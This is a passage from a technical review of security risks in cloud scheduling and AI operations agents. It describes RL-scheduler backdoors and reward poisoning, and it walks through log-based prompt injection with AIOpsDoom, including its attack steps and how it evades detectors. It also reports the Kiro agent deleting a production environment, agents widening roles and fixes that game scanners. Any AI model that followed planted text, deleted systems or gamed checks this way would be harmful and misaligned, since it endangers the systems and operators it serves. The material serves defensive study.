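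Shao and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure Functions, using one of their own accounts as the attacker and another as the victim. The attacker ran 64 function applications and reached at least one of the victim's machines in all five attempts. The Azure experiments cost the attacker less than $25 in total. The researchers stole no data, and Microsoft did not classify the finding as a vulnerability because it already has defences against side channels. This is reasonable if those defences hold, but it leaves them as the main protection for customers who share a machine.

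Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler called Double-Dip, which first looks for a server already running the customer's functions, and otherwise picks the one with the fewest customers. With ten attacker accounts, it reduced the co-location rate in simulation from 78.1 per cent under Helper to 11.8 per cent. With 50 accounts the rate was still 30.6 per cent, because Double-Dip mixes customers when it runs out of room. A dedicated server would guarantee isolation, but for an example workload on Amazon it would cost at least $323 a month, compared with about $17 for the shared service.

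Engineers wrote all four rules in the table. To exploit such a rule, an attacker works out what it is and submits functions that satisfy it. A learned scheduler has no written rule, so the attacker has to make a workload look like one that the model would place beside the victim. Shao and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Makrani and others, who disguised the hardware activity of the attacker's program to mislead schedulers based on machine learning. A policy trained for speed might also learn to reuse servers and group similar jobs because doing so saves time, and it would then have the same weaknesses as the written rules. None of these experiments tested this.

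### Tenants who shape their own signals

Schedulers depend on information that tenants supply or influence, such as how much memory a job needs and how long it will run. Tenants can distort this information without being malicious. Under dominant resource fairness, a widely used sharing rule, the scheduler evens out users' largest shares of any one resource. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) gives an example with two users whose tasks have the same requirements. Each gets room for two tasks if both report honestly, but if one reports a multiple of the true demand, that user can get room for three tasks, leaving the other with room for one.

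Users face a similar choice with running times. In research computing, they commonly state a time limit, and the system stops any job that exceeds it. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) describes a longer limit as a form of insurance that makes the system less likely to stop the job but usually means a longer wait. The paper presents this as a model of users' behaviour and does not include it in its simulations.

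These problems affect written rules too, but a learned policy makes it harder to know which false reports would benefit a job's owner. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) studied a scheduler that accepts or rejects each job on arrival, based on the value, duration and resource demand its owner reports. They searched for lies that would leave an owner better off. At the most exploitable point in its training, an unrestricted neural network had such a lie in 43 per cent of the states they audited. The equivalent figure for a network restricted only in how it responded to reported value was 29 per cent. By the end of training, the unrestricted network charged nothing, and they found no profitable lies.

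Their remedy has two parts. The first is a network built so that reporting a higher value can never reduce a job's chance of acceptance, and reporting a longer duration or larger demand can never increase it. The second is a payment equal to the lowest value that the scheduler would have accepted, with everything else unchanged. Suppose that this threshold is 8:

1. An owner who values the job at 10 pays 8 and gains 2, whether the report is 10 or 20.
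2. An owner who values it at 6 can get it accepted by reporting 9, but pays 8 and loses 2.
3. An owner who exaggerates the duration or demand faces a threshold of at least 8, so this cannot help.
4. An owner who understates them gets too little time or capacity to finish the job, but still pays.

Honesty is always a best choice, whatever values the network learned in training. On a simulated workload designed to need a flexible network, the scheduler achieved 97.8 per cent of an upper bound on total value, while accepting jobs in order of arrival achieved 89.0 per cent. On one of the other workloads, the scheduler reached 91.2 per cent and another restricted network reached 94.6 per cent, so the best design depends on the workload.

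All of these tests used simulated streams of jobs. The proof assumes that owners cannot lie about when a job arrives and that each deals with the scheduler only once. More importantly for security, it assumes that owners care only about completing their jobs and how much they pay. An attacker who wants to run next to a particular victim has a different goal and may be willing to pay for a job that produces nothing useful.

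Attackers can also distort demand without filing a false report. *JANUS* (2026) describes an attack on satellite networks in which the attacker sends traffic that makes the scheduler's normal response to demand deprive other areas of service, without needing to change the scheduler's code. Learned schedulers and those that rank areas by demand are both vulnerable because they use traffic to infer where service is needed. Satellite networks are very different from Kubernetes clusters, but cluster schedulers also respond to load that tenants can create. Misleading a language model with text planted in logs is a different problem because the attacker supplies instructions, not just numbers.

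### How learned schedulers cope with bad data

A scheduler may receive bad data without any attack. Telemetry arrives late, and workloads change suddenly. Khilji and colleagues point out that these conditions resemble known attacks on reinforcement learning, and tested whether they hurt learned controllers more than conventional ones. (The "incentives" in their title are those of academic publishing, not of tenants.)

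One study re-ran DeepRM, Decima and Rossi's autoscaler under three disturbances: delayed observations, workloads with a few very large jobs or long service times, and small malicious changes to the learned policy's input. Before the disturbed tests, the researchers recorded a prediction for each combination of system and disturbance, always that the learned controller would perform worse than a conventional one supplied with its published code. Seven of the nine predictions failed, with 30 paired runs or workload windows per test.

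Khilji and colleagues do not take this as evidence that learned controllers are robust, because several of the conventional controllers were weak baselines. When observations arrived ten seconds late, Rossi's autoscaler beat the threshold rule in its simulator by 965 cost units, largely because the rule kept switching between too few copies and too many. Its advantage over a controller modelled on Kubernetes' standard autoscaler was only 23 units. The standard design had a lower cost in the other three conditions, including the one with no disturbance.

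The results for Decima were more mixed. Its released code lacked what was needed to check the published 21 per cent improvement, and Decima beat the strongest conventional scheduler in that code by 3.0 per cent. But it also beat a stronger scheduler that Khilji and colleagues wrote, in all four conditions. Its advantage under delay was inconsistent, because the supplied conventional scheduler did better when the delay was smaller than in the main test.

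The malicious changes, which matter most for security, altered DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8 per cent of states, but DeepRM still had a lower average slowdown than the conventional rule. Acceptable performance is therefore weak evidence that isolation is intact, because an attacker could change many placements without making performance noticeably worse. The experiment could not test this, because DeepRM treats the cluster as one pool and does not choose which machine runs a job.

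The study covers only three systems, and two of them share some designers. The public simulators leave out competition for shared hardware, and the researchers did not test interference between tenants or tampering with rewards. They also report that reinforcement learning has not reached production orchestration at scale, so the evidence comes from research prototypes.

### Poisoned training and hidden triggers

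An attacker who can interfere with training can change the policy itself. In *data poisoning*, the attacker alters what the model learns from. This can create a *backdoor*, where the policy behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they alter the states, actions, rewards or model.

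Yu, Liu and colleagues built a backdoor into a cloud job scheduler in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They assumed a company had outsourced the training to a dishonest third party. The scheduler assigned 1,000 simulated jobs to ten virtual machines and received a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The trigger was a sequence of four to six jobs in which a measured quantity changed by set amounts, so no single job looked suspicious. Whenever the sequence occurred in training, the attacker replaced the reward $r$ with $1 - r$ for the next three to seven decisions, which taught the scheduler to make bad placements after the trigger.

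Without the trigger, the scheduler kept 97.8 per cent of a clean scheduler's performance. When the trigger appeared, performance fell in 97.5 per cent of cases. A tenant who knew the trigger pattern could activate the backdoor by submitting jobs. In the experiment, the attacks slowed jobs, but response times recovered soon after each one. The experiment had no separate tenants, so it provides no evidence about loss of isolation between them.

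A backdoor that forces one particular action would be more dangerous for isolation. Earlier attacks rewarded the desired action with a fixed bonus whenever the trigger appeared. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that this can fail, because another action may lead to larger rewards later or because the bonus may distort normal behaviour. In its attack, the adversary waits until a training episode ends, estimates how much later reward each step led to, and adjusts the poisoned rewards to cancel that effect. In the paper's mathematical model, the best policy then always takes the attacker's chosen action after the trigger and otherwise behaves as if nobody had tampered with it. The attacker needs access to the system that runs the training, but can succeed by altering less than 0.05 per cent of the observations.

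Rathbun and colleagues tested their attack on robot navigation, video games, simulated driving and stock trading, but not on a cluster scheduler. If it also worked on a scheduler that picks a machine for each job, an attacker could make the scheduler place a job on a machine that hosts an untrusted tenant.

An attacker may not need to change the rewards, only delay or drop them. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that does this, so that the learner credits the wrong actions. Depending on the timing, the resulting policy performed poorly or took actions the attacker wanted. Using time stamps to force rewards to arrive in order did little to stop the attack. The paper demonstrated the attack only on the Atari games Pong and Breakout, and the "scheduler" its attacker controls orders the learner's own computing tasks rather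 than a cluster's workloads. Late telemetry is common in clusters, which might make a deliberate delay hard to notice, but the paper did not test this.

Only the experiment by Yu and colleagues involved job scheduling, and it was a small simulation. However, *DL2* had already listed malicious input as an issue for practical deployment in 2019 and suggested monitoring for unusual scheduling decisions. A hard constraint outside the model is useful because it does not depend on how the model was trained. If a filter has removed machine A from the options, even a poisoned policy cannot choose it. Proving that the policy itself is safe would require formal verification.

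### From a bad placement to stolen permissions

Unsafe scheduling can lead to poor performance, lost isolation or escalated permissions, and these need different defences. A scheduler that only ranks machines cannot by itself escalate permissions, because it cannot output a request to grant a role. Even a fully poisoned policy can only return a bad ranking. Theft of the scheduler's service-account token is a separate risk that exists with any scheduling rule.

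A bad placement can be one step in a privilege escalation. An attacker on the same machine as a privileged program might extract its token through a side channel. More directly, the scheduler might move the privileged program onto a machine that the attacker already controls. The KubeVirt attack caused such a move by using excessive permissions over other nodes, but an attacker who could influence a learned scheduler might not need those permissions. Keeping privileged programs on nodes reserved for them would block both attacks, provided that the attacker cannot change the labels that mark those nodes.

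Lost isolation is also harder to notice than poor performance. Administrators already monitor response times, so they would probably see the slow jobs that the backdoor by Yu and colleagues caused. In the two-machine example, the unsafe choice is faster, so the usual performance charts would show an improvement. To detect the problem, administrators would need to record which tenants share each machine and compare that record with the intended isolation.

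## How do language models introduce misconfigurations?

A language model that writes configuration files can change security settings, unlike a scheduler that only ranks machines, and it can introduce a misconfiguration without any attacker or stolen credential. One reason is that people usually ask for what a system should do, while many security settings limit what else it can do.

### From a request to a configuration file

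Suppose an administrator asks an operations agent to run a price report in an online shop's namespace. The agent's software sends the request to a language model along with standing instructions. The model writes a configuration file one piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. The request names only the program and the namespace, so the model either fills in the other settings from patterns in its training data or leaves them out, in which case Kubernetes applies its defaults.

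Depending on the request, the file may be:

- a Kubernetes manifest, which describes an object such as a pod and goes to the API server
- an infrastructure template, for example for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud storage, networks and other resources from text files
- an access policy, such as an RBAC role

These files differ in how directly they take effect. In some of the studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, the model only advises a developer, and in others the generated file goes through further checks before use. The most direct case is CollabIoT, where model-written access policies feed the mechanism that sets the permissions of connected devices. A mistake there could become a real permission without a person reading the file.

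Before Terraform changes anything, its `validate` command can check whether a file is well formed and consistent, and `plan` can show what it would create, alter or delete. Neither command checks whether the result is secure, so engineers use scanners such as Checkov and Trivy, which compare the file with a list of security rules without running it.

### A valid manifest with two faults

In answer to the request for a price report, a model might write this manifest:

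```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: price-report
  namespace: shop
spec:
  serviceAccountName: shop-installer
  containers:
  - name: report
    image: registry.example/price-report:1.4
    securityContext:
      privileged: true
```

The first fault is in the last line, which makes the container privileged. Some storage and network tools need the access to the node that this gives, but a price report does not. An attacker who found a flaw in the report program could use that access to gain control of the node as well.

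The second fault is the service account, `shop-installer`. In this fictional cluster, an administrator once bound it to `cluster-admin` so that it could set up the shop. The report only has to read a price list, but its pod now holds a token for an account that controls the whole cluster. This fault is harder to spot because the binding is in a different file. A scanner that reads only the manifest can flag `privileged: true`, but it cannot determine the account's permissions.

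The file is valid because `privileged` can be either `true` or `false`. It can be deployed if the requester has permission to create pods in `shop` and no admission check blocks privileged pods. The report would run without errors, so a test of whether it works would miss both faults.

A model can also weaken a manifest by leaving out a setting. *LLMSecConfig* (Ye, Le and Babar, 2025) discusses `allowPrivilegeEscalation`, which determines whether a process in a container can gain more privileges than the process that started it. This is allowed by default, so Checkov's rule passes a container only if its file explicitly sets `allowPrivilegeEscalation` to `false`.

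### How much generated Terraform passes each test

Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, measured syntax, deployability and security separately. They gave seven models 17 tasks for Amazon's cloud, covering storage, encryption keys and networks. Each task had six versions, combining two prompt styles with three levels of security advice. Each model answered every version five times, producing 510 files per model. A file passed the Checkov scanner if it broke none of the rules, and passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or above.

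| Model | Passed `validate` | Valid files that passed `plan` | Passed Checkov, with detailed security advice | Passed Trivy, with detailed security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 82.3% | 0% | 7.3% |

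The two remaining models, both small, wrote valid files about a quarter of the time or less.

WizardCoder wrote valid Terraform nearly as often as Gemini, but almost none of it passed either scanner. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of valid files but did poorly on both security tests. Files most often failed `plan` because the model declared a variable without giving it a value, an error that has little to do with security.

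The security figures in the table come from prompts that listed the scanners' rules and the settings needed to satisfy them. When the prompt did not mention security, only 4 of Claude Opus 4's 134 files passed Trivy, and none passed Checkov. More detailed advice did not always help. GPT-5.4 produced 51 files that passed Trivy when given general security advice, but only 24 when given detailed advice. Vargas and colleagues attribute the drop to more elaborate encryption and logging settings, which depended on each other in ways Trivy could not resolve.

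The files are more secure than their low Checkov scores suggest. They most often broke two rules, which require notifications about storage events and copies of stored data in a second region. These measures help with monitoring and disaster recovery, but a system without them can still keep intruders out. Trivy's results are probably a better guide to serious weaknesses.

The security scores leave out files that failed `validate`, which often happened on complex encryption and network tasks. The models therefore received no security score on some of the tasks where security mattered most.

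### Are people any better?

A low pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people's files would do on the same test. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used three scanners to check 1,196 model-written files and 634 templates written by people. The 12 model configurations covered nine models from six companies, some of them in more than one reasoning mode. Shaw compared the files by density:

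$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{number of scanner findings}}{\text{number of resources the file declares}}$$

Density is lower in larger files. In the human templates, it was 4.51 for files declaring one resource and 1.10 for files declaring 20 or more. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size and found that every configuration's density was between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human figure. The ratio was highest for single-resource files, at 4.9, and fell to 1.4 for the largest files, where the difference was not statistically significant. Shaw points out that people are least likely to review short files carefully.

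Raw counts of findings would have been misleading. Phi3, a small model, had the fewest because it produced almost no usable infrastructure, but it had the most per resource.

The comparison has two important weaknesses. First, many of the 100 prompts specified a security state, as Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, discovered by auditing the published data. Shaw later counted 52 that asked for an insecure configuration, such as a server with an open port, so a model that followed instructions would collect findings. After removing those prompts, Shaw still found densities 2.4 to 3.9 times the human figure, or 2.5 to 4.2 times using Chauhan's classification. Second, only 10 to 15 prompts, depending on who classified them, specified function alone, which is too few to show how secure a model's files are when security isn't specified.

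The other weakness is that the human-written templates were not for the same tasks as the generated ones. Many were curated examples, which may be simpler or more polished than what an engineer would write at work. The study is good evidence that generated files have more findings per resource than published human ones, but not that an engineer given the same request would have written a safer file.

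Shaw also found that between 27 and 35 per cent of files from the leading models were valid. This is a far smaller share than in the tests by Vargas and colleagues, probably because 40 of Shaw's tasks called for large systems with many components. Validity and density were not correlated across the models, so a company cannot use one to predict the other.

Turning on a vendor's reasoning mode helped slightly, reducing density on simple tasks by 13.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the model to think step by step reduced it by 1.3 per cent, which could easily be chance.

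Both studies provide better evidence about Terraform than about Kubernetes or access policies. Shaw's tests included 120 Kubernetes files, but the software undercounted the resources in them, so their density of findings cannot be compared with that of other formats. Identity and access was the second-largest named group, with 2,849 findings to networking's 4,554, but these raw counts don't give the share of policies that were too broad. Vargas and colleagues left access management for future work.

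Shaw suggests that the insecure settings may come from training data, because public code often contains permissive defaults. Neither study tested this, but public Kubernetes files contain many such faults. Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, scanned 10,000 files and found 14,375 distinct misconfigurations. Only 1.54 per cent were of high severity, but more than half of the misconfigurations in service accounts, roles and role bindings were of medium or high severity.

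Between the early and stable versions of 73 Helm charts, developers corrected 55 per cent of the faults in resource limits and health checks, but only 16 per cent of those in access and privileges. A model trained on stable, widely used charts would still have many examples of excessive permissions in its training data.

### Widening a role to clear an error

An agent that repairs running systems can also weaken security when it meets an access-denied error. Suppose the price report runs under a suitably limited account, which lacks permission to read the ConfigMap (an object for ordinary settings) that contains the prices. The API server refuses the request and the report stops. An administrator asks the agent to get it working, and the agent has several options:

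| Repair | Does the report work? | What else the account can do |
|---|---|---|
| Allow "get" on that one ConfigMap | Yes | Nothing more |
| Allow every action on every resource in `shop` | Yes | Read the shop's Secrets and delete its workloads |
| Bind the account to `cluster-admin` | Yes | Anything in the cluster |

Let $N$ be the set of permissions the report needs and $P$ the set its account holds. The report works whenever $N \subseteq P$. The excess permissions, $P \setminus N$, don't affect this, so an agent that only checks for success would treat all three repairs as equally good.

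Broad repairs may also be faster than narrow ones. A program usually stops at its first refused request, so each attempt may reveal only one missing permission. If five are missing, the agent might need five narrow repairs, but only one if it uses a wildcard that covers them all. Training that rewarded agents for finishing tasks quickly would then favour the wildcard, unless it also penalised excess permissions.

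The API server prevents users from granting rights they don't have. This would stop an agent with a narrow role from binding the report workload's service account to `cluster-admin`, but it wouldn't stop an agent using an administrator's credentials. It also wouldn't stop an agent that can edit workloads from switching the report workload to a more powerful service account.

People take the same shortcut. Yakim found wildcards in operators, and *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey in which 84.5 per cent of Terraform repositories gave administrator rights by default. The benchmarks by Vargas and colleagues and by Shaw do not measure how often agents do this, because their models only wrote files and never had a request refused in a running system.

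Models can also help narrow roles. *KubeGuard* (2025) presents a system in which a language model writes and refines Kubernetes roles using manifests and logs of cluster activity. Logs help show which permissions a program needs, but they may miss rare tasks such as restoring a backup. A role based only on last month's logs could make such a task fail, and someone fixing it under pressure might grant too many permissions.

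### Using models to repair misconfigurations

LLMSecConfig, the system that Ye and colleagues developed, repairs Kubernetes files in a loop:

1. Checkov scans the file and reports which rules it breaks.
2. The system retrieves the source code and documentation for each of those rules.
3. A language model uses this material to write a corrected file.
4. The system checks the syntax and runs Checkov again. It repeats the process until no problems remain or it runs out of attempts.

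Ye and colleagues report a 94.3 per cent success rate on 1,000 real configurations, compared with 40.2 per cent for a GPT-4o-mini baseline. Their method introduced new errors at a rate of 0.024. The extra material probably matters because some repairs involve several settings. For example, the Linux privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN overrides `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false`, so the model has to remove that privilege too.

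Ghorab and colleagues tested newer models on 10,000 files with 13,495 distinct misconfigurations. They counted a fault as corrected if the new file matched Kubernetes' official schemas and triggered no rule in any of three scanners. When GPT-5.4 received only the faulty file, it corrected 44.4 per cent of the faults, and 30.5 per cent of its results could not be parsed. Naming the type of fault raised the correction rate to 89.9 per cent, and adding a description raised it to 90.6 per cent. The rate reached 98.6 per cent with Kubecurity, a rule-based program that repairs a file's structure before and after the model edits it.

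The models also introduced new faults. GPT-5.4 added 519 when given only the type of fault, and 79 when given the description and Kubecurity. Some of the study's other counts are doubtful. For five of the six models, the figures are identical for the prompts with the least and the most information, which suggests a copying error.

Neither study shows that the repaired applications still worked. Ye and colleagues say that their system preserves an application's functions, but they describe validating repairs only with a syntax check and another scan. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that passing static checks does not guarantee that a program behaves as before. One repair they recommend makes a container's file system read-only, which would break any program that has to write temporary files there. Kubecurity deletes invalid or obsolete sections, and a scanner would not detect if the application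 needed something in a deleted section.

A repair can clear a scanner's finding but break the application, or get the application working but weaken security. *TerraProbe* examines "deceptive fixes" in Terraform, testing repairs at five levels because removing the reported fault is not enough to make a repair trustworthy. Its tests include a comparison of Terraform's planned changes, which could reveal, for example, that a model had removed a finding about a storage bucket by deleting the bucket.

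Scanner feedback works better for some rules than for others. When Vargas and colleagues gave the models their scan results and one chance to revise, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 17.7 to 61.4 per cent on Trivy, but only from 0.5 to 2.8 per cent on Checkov. They suggest that this is because Trivy identifies a specific problem in a specific resource, while many of Checkov's rules require new components, such as encryption or logging.

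Giving a model more attempts may make a file less secure. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for reporting only the best score so far. If a file passes 60, 80 and then 70 per cent of its checks in successive rounds, those studies would report 60, 80 and 80, but an agent that applies its latest version would deploy the one that scored 70.

### The Kiro interruption

An agent can also do damage when people give it excessive permissions. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported such a case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which interrupted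 a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The changes did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

Amazon rejected this account in a public statement, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a misconfigured role had caused the problem and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual changes. The interruption affected one service, the spending tracker AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

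According to The Decoder, Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which is consistent with the newspaper's report that the agent had the engineer's permissions. A narrower role could have prevented the deletion whether a person or an agent attempted it, so Amazon is right that access settings were a cause. But Amazon didn't explain in its statement why the agent deleted the environment, or say whether an engineer would have done the same. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

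Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. That gives little protection if engineers let the agent work without intervening, which a senior AWS employee told the newspaper they had done. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with user error as the sole explanation. However, a second reviewer can catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's, so the new rule doesn't show whose mistake mattered more.

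The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later said that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

Quinn (2026) notes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon published another rebuttal on 11 March, this one about outages at its online shop, Amazon.com. Amazon said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and again blamed user error, but added that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than they should have.

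In the December case, neither side mentions an attacker or says that Kiro widened its own permissions. The engineer's role already allowed the deletion.

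## Can an attacker steer a language-model agent through the data it reads?

Neither side in the Kiro dispute mentioned an attacker. But an outsider might be able to make an operations agent carry out an equally harmful change, because these agents read text that outsiders help to write. For example, when a visitor to a web shop requests a page that does not exist, the server may log the error along with the address the visitor typed. An agent that investigates the errors will then read the visitor's text.

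In a prompt injection attack, an attacker supplies text that makes a language model depart from the task its user set. The attack is indirect if the text is in material the model retrieves, such as a web page or a log. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a breach of the boundary between data and instructions. The boundary is weak because a model receives both as text. Unlike poisoning a learned scheduler, this attack needs no access to training.

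Outsiders can write to many of the sources an operations agent reads. Logs may contain usernames from failed logins, traces may contain requested web addresses, and a customer may write an entire support ticket. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that cloud providers also record the names of stored files exactly as users chose them. These exact records help human investigators, but they also carry an attacker's text to any model that reads the logs.

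### From a web request to a privileged change

Suppose an operations agent looks after a web shop on Kubernetes. An attack could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker examines the public website to learn what software it runs.
2. The attacker sends requests that are bound to fail, with text in a field that the shop logs. The text gives a false reason for the failures and recommends a "repair" that would weaken the system.
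3. The failures trigger an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the logs and adopts the false reason as its diagnosis.
5. The agent carries out the repair, for example by replacing the database with an older version.
6. The attacker exploits a known flaw in that version.

The agent has become a confused deputy. The attacker has no account in the cluster, but the API server accepts the change because the agent's account has permission to make it.

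The attacker can use the agent's permissions without stealing its token. A map of accounts, roles, pods and Secrets, such as the one Bloodhound-Kube draws, would not reveal this route because the attacker reaches the agent through text that it reads. An administrator would also need to know which outsiders can write to the data each privileged agent reads.

If the agent only recommends repairs, an engineer may apply a harmful one, and the attack then uses the engineer's permissions. The engineer could notice that a recommendation makes no sense, but the agent may make the advice more convincing.

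### How often does the attack work?

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues automated this attack with a tool called AIOpsDoom, described in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (August 2025; later version at USENIX Security 2026). "AIOps" is short for AI for IT operations. Their attacker can use only the target's public interface, and doesn't know which model the agent uses, which inputs the system logs or whether a person approves repairs. Earlier research on misleading automated network defences assumed that the attacker had already compromised part of the system.

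AIOpsDoom collects the addresses and input fields of a web application, then sends faulty requests to them. It concentrates on errors because developers usually log errors with the input that caused them. The number of planted entries per 100 requests averaged about 75 in one application, 22 in another and 6 in a third.

Pasquini and colleagues tested two agents, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran the tests in AIOpsLab, the environment for operations agents that Wu and colleagues included in their review, using its three sample applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises the workflow and draws on past failures. Both agents could read telemetry and run commands.

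The researchers tried to induce three harmful repairs. They ran every combination of application, agent, model and repair five times, 180 runs in total, and the attack succeeded in 90 per cent of them.

| What varied | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet | 97% |
| | AstronomyShop | 92% |
| | HotelReservation | 82% |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
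| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Install an older, vulnerable version | 93% |
| | Add a software source that the attacker controls | 88% |
| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |

A run counted as a success if the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, whether the agent carried it out or only recommended it, so the 90 per cent success rate is not the share of systems that an attacker would have taken over. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the remedies matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand.

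The differences between applications show that the attack depends on how much of the telemetry outsiders can influence. In HotelReservation, they could plant text only in the web addresses recorded in traces, and URL encoding garbled the text. AstronomyShop had more telemetry that outsiders could not influence, so an agent was less likely to come across a planted entry.

The attack can work without triggering an alert. Flash with GPT-4.1 adopted the harmful repair in 11 of 15 runs when it inspected the applications without an alert, as a scheduled agent would.

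GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o, partly because it was better at noticing that the planted entries looked malformed and out of place. Both models are now old, so the 90 per cent figure may overstate the risk with current ones, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend. A lower success rate would also not be enough by itself, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

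$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 20$, this is about 88 per cent. Real attempts against the same agent would not be fully independent, and repeated failures might alert the company, so the true figure would probably be lower.

In one run the paper describes in detail, the agent's false diagnosis included the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned. Pasquini and colleagues argue that such details could make a harmful repair more convincing to a reviewer. This is plausible, but their experiments did not include human reviewers.

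### Can software detect the planted text?

Models have become fairly good at recognising crude prompt injections. Pasquini and colleagues replaced their tailored text with ten standard triggers, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and ran each three times in the setting that had been easiest to attack. None of the triggers worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6 per cent of runs, ignored it in 42.9 per cent, and ran out of steps in the rest.

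AIOpsDoom's text is different because the agent can follow it without abandoning its task. The agent is looking for a cause and a repair, and the text supplies both. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy their stated objective.

Software that scans text for prompt injections also failed because of this difference. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted entry. DataSentinel, a research system trained to detect attacks adapted to evade it, caught only 15 per cent. None of the three flagged harmless text, but they would provide little protection against this attack.

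Zhang and colleagues propose monitoring tool output for a shift from data to instructions, such as a command in a field that should contain a status. This might catch a planted repair phrased as a command, but a false diagnosis phrased as a statement of fact would look much like an ordinary log message.

### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, does not try to judge whether a text is malicious. It hides all text in telemetry that it knows an outsider could have written, in four steps:

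1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's request generator on the application, with a harmless marker in place of the attack text.
2. AIOpsShield searches the telemetry for the marker, which shows the fields that outsiders can fill.
3. A language model writes a template for each kind of entry found, so that software can pick out those fields.
4. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels.

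For example, a strange username in a failed login might become "User#12". The same username always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused many errors. Human investigators can still read the original logs.

AIOpsShield needed 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When the researchers repeated their original attacks against it, none succeeded. They had not adapted the attacks to AIOpsShield, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

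Such an attacker would look for text that the templates miss. The first step might miss an input field, or a software update might add one after the templates were written. Pasquini and colleagues consider a missed field unlikely if the setup is thorough, because defenders can see the application's code and most attackers can't. They acknowledge that the automatically generated templates may contain errors and recommend checking them by hand. The templates may also miss telemetry without a regular structure.

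Masking is harder to apply to support tickets than to logs. Masking a username in a log usually removes little that an agent needs, but a customer's description of a fault is often the whole purpose of the ticket. The same problem affects company manuals and past incident reports, which an agent needs to read in full. AIOpsShield was not designed for attackers who can plant text in such sources or tamper with the agent's tools.

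Masking seemed to do little harm to agents' normal work. On 12 tasks without an attack, each attempted three times, Flash with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. But the agent failed every run of five tasks in both conditions, so those tasks could not show any loss. The tasks also covered only two faults, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither seems to require reading what outsiders typed. A service that crashes when it receives a particular character would be a better test, because the masked text would contain the cause.

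Even with perfect masking, outsiders can still influence an agent by causing a burst of errors or a rise in load. The agent may respond by restarting a service or adding copies of it.

### Checking one signal against another

In their survey, Bilal and colleagues propose comparing metrics, traces and logs before an agent relies on them. Let $\phi_m$, $\phi_t$ and $\phi_\ell$ be comparable measurements derived from the three sources. The evidence passes if

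$$d(\phi_m, \phi_t, \phi_\ell) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ measures how much the sources disagree and $\delta$ is a limit chosen from clean data. If the disagreement is larger, the agent has to seek more confirmation or work with less autonomy.

This check would help against a compromised machine that reports false errors. If the machine's logs showed 150 failed requests in a minute, but metrics and traces from elsewhere showed none, the check would fail and the agent would not act on the logs alone.

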